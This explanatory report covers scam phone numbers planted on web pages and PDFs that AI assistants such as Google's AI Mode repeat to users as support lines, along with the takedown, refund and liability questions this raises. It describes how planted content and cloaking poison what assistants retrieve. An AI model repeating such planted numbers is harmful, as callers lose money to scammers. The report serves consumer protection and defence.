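A brand's clear public warning may not stop an assistant from giving out wrong numbers. The Indian food delivery company Swiggy states on its website that it has no customer care phone lines, but Tech Edition (2025) found that Google's AI Mode listed three numbers as contact options. One was for businesses joining Swiggy as partners, and the other two appeared in no official directory. Tech Edition doesn't establish that scammers owned those two, but it mentions a 65-year-old man who lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for a Swiggy call centre.

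The British phone company Virgin Media O2 says it has dealt with cases in which customers called fake support numbers and lost money. It blocks known scam numbers on its network and asks people to report suspicious ones by texting 7726, which works on any British network. It has also flagged more than a billion suspicious incoming calls, but these warnings don't help someone who calls a number that an assistant gave them.

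In Virgin Media O2's survey, 13 percent of people in Britain said that a search engine or AI tool had shown them a fake customer service number. The figure doesn't separate AI answers from search results, and people can report only the fakes they recognised.

Blocking a number on one network protects only that network's customers. The company that supplied the number can disconnect it for everyone, but it needs evidence first, because a competitor could falsely report an honest firm. *Scammers are hiding behind Google's ‘click-to-call’ ads* describes calls that the consumer organisation Which? made to numbers in fake search ads for the mobile company Three. Some of the numbers no longer worked, while others reached people who pretended to be Three's staff, one of whom asked for the caller's password.

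A domain registrar, which sells web addresses, can suspend a fake shop's address, which takes the whole site offline. Doing the same over a false PDF on a university's website wouldn't be sensible, because it would take the university offline too. Graphika found that many planted PDFs were on subdomains running WordPress, a common program for building websites. Only someone with access to such a site can remove the file without disrupting everything else.

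### Why takedowns fall short

Copies and archived versions of a page can continue to supply a false number to assistants after the original is deleted. Suppose a scammer has put a number on 50 pages, and each has a 95 percent chance of being removed within a week of a report. If the removals are independent, the chance that all 50 are gone within that week is about 8 percent. On average, two or three remain, and one may be enough for an assistant to repeat the number if no other page answers the customer's question.

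Criminals can also replace pages quickly. The DFIR Report describes an operation it calls BengalSEO, which promotes a network of web pages that install malicious software or persuade people to call scam call centres. A rotating set of web addresses sends visitors to the harmful pages, so suspending one address may not stop the operation. BengalSEO also uses cloaking, which shows different content to different visitors, so a hosting company employee investigating a complaint might see a harmless page.

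Disconnecting the phone number makes every copy of the page useless to the scammer at once, including archived ones. The scammer can get a new number, but then has to replace all 50 pages and wait for search engines to find the new versions. Planted numbers also seem to stay in use longer than those in emails, which gives phone companies more time to act.

The AI company can get a similar result by blocking the number in its answers. This could take effect before any website or phone company responds, but it wouldn't protect people who use another assistant or an ordinary search engine. The best response to a confirmed scam number would be to block it, disconnect it and report the pages that list it at the same time, which would require companies to share reports. Virgin Media O2 already works with banks and technology companies through Stop Scams UK, an industry group that shares data on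 fraud.

### Whether victims get their money back

A victim's best chance of avoiding a loss is for the card company to stop the payment before it goes through. American Express did this for Marcia Hannon, the traveller who called a fake Swiss airline number, even though she had approved the charge. Couch-Friedman writes that banks sometimes absorb such losses to avoid a long investigation, but that these goodwill refunds are becoming less common.

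In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act protects credit card customers against unauthorised charges and billing errors. A payment that the victim approved is harder to dispute, especially if the paperwork looks normal. Couch-Friedman told Chieffi that many scam call centres can make the airline's name appear as the merchant on a card statement. Banks then mistake the charge for a real airline purchase, and victims lose their disputes. One customer who had called a false Air Canada number recovered her money, but only after a long dispute and with Couch-Friedman's help.

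Elliott Advocacy's *The laws of physics say you can’t be in two places* describes a traveller, Kim Calla, who found a false number for the airline TAP through Google. The person who answered claimed that she had no tickets. Her card company flagged a fraudulent charge of $16,935 in time to prevent the theft. But Calla still believed that she had no booking, so she bought two more tickets from TAP for $2,301 with a Capital One card. Half an hour later, she learned that her original tickets were valid.

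Capital One rejected Calla's dispute over the second purchase. Elliott Advocacy argues that a duplicate booking usually counts as a billing error and blames automated decisions, but offers no evidence that software decided this case. Some of its readers defended the bank because TAP was a genuine merchant and had supplied the tickets. The scammer's lies led to both charges, but only the first was an attempted theft. TAP eventually refunded Calla after Elliott Advocacy intervened.

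British card rules can produce the same result. In a gift-card scam case, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial companies, found that American Express could not have recovered the money from the shop. The shop had supplied a genuine gift card, so there were no grounds for a chargeback (a reversal of a card payment). A claim under Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, which can make a card company liable when a merchant breaks a contract or misrepresents something, would also have failed because the shop had done neither. A victim who paid a fake airline desk directly might have a better claim, because the merchant itself would have lied.

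Different rules apply to bank transfers. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits customers' losses from unauthorised transfers but generally doesn't cover transfers that customers are tricked into making themselves. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The British rule excludes card payments. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed that banks should refund customers deceived by someone posing as their own bank. That provision doesn't apply yet, and it wouldn't cover a scammer posing as an airline's help desk.

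In all these arrangements, the loss falls on the victim, a merchant or a financial company, not on the company whose assistant supplied the number. The AI company therefore has less financial reason to check numbers. In the invented refund example, victims lost $18,000 over 50,000 questions, or 36 cents a question. If checking each number against the airline's website cost one cent, the AI company could prevent most of that loss for $500, but the savings would go to other people. Complaints and bad publicity give it some incentive to check, and legal liability would too.

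### Liability in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online companies from lawsuits over content that other people publish on their services. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains that this protection doesn't apply if the company is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content.

This test may apply differently depending on how the false number got into the answer. If a model invented the number, the AI company can hardly blame another publisher. If the assistant copied the number from a planted PDF, the company can argue that the scammer created it. If the assistant copied the number but added that it was the airline's "official" line, the case falls between these two, because the model may have supplied the most persuasive word.

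Courts are only beginning to consider these questions. In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a solar company alleges that an AI Overview showed potential customers a false claim that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites the case as a test of Section 230. According to Claims Journal (2026), a Delaware judge ruled in July 2026 on Google's motion to dismiss a similar lawsuit by a man named Starbuck, but did not decide the new questions about AI.

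A third case, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns AI tools that help advertisers make ads. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, think the ruling could make it easier to sue platforms that offer these tools, because a court might treat the platform as a creator of the ad. But the ruling came at an early stage, when courts assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the judge made no findings of fact. Also, an assistant's answer to a customer isn't normally an ad.

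None of these three lawsuits involves a false phone number, and the two against Google were filed by people or companies that an AI system allegedly defamed. A scam victim would need a different legal argument, such as negligence. The victim would have to prove that the assistant gave them the number, which could be difficult without a screenshot, and that the AI company should be liable for a loss that a criminal directly caused.

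### Liability in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The closest European ruling came on 28 May 2026, when a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. The court classified the overviews as Google's own content, so Google couldn't use the protections that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to hosting companies and search engines. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers this theory of liability more unusual than the false statements.

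Google's AI wrongly linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes that one overview began with "Yes" and said a publisher was known for dubious practices. The Munich court reasoned that the overviews used their own words and structure, unlike a list of links. According to ASIS International (2026), the publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop, but Google didn't correct the statements.

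Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that the connections Google's AI drew between the publishers and the scams were not in any of the linked sources. A planted phone number, by contrast, does appear in a source, so Google could argue that it only passed on someone else's false statement. The court's reasoning might still cover an overview that presented the number, in its own words, as an airline's official number.

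The ruling protects companies' reputations through a temporary injunction, which stops Google from repeating the statements but doesn't compensate anyone who lost money. An airline might try a similar claim to have a scammer's number removed from an overview, but it would have to show that the false number harmed its own rights. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

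EU legislation offers scam victims little more. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as money paid to a scammer. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Payment rules agreed in November 2025 would let banks recover the money they refund to victims from online platforms that fail to remove fraudulent content after learning of it. It's unclear whether an AI assistant would count as a platform.

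In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act requires search services to reduce the risk that people encounter illegal content, including fraud. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that the Act covers AI tools that search several websites. Ofcom can fine companies that break the rules, but the fines don't go to victims. A victim could sue for negligence, but English courts usually award compensation for a purely financial loss from bad information only if the provider took responsibility for its accuracy. An AI company could argue that it didn't take responsibility because it warned users that answers may contain mistakes.
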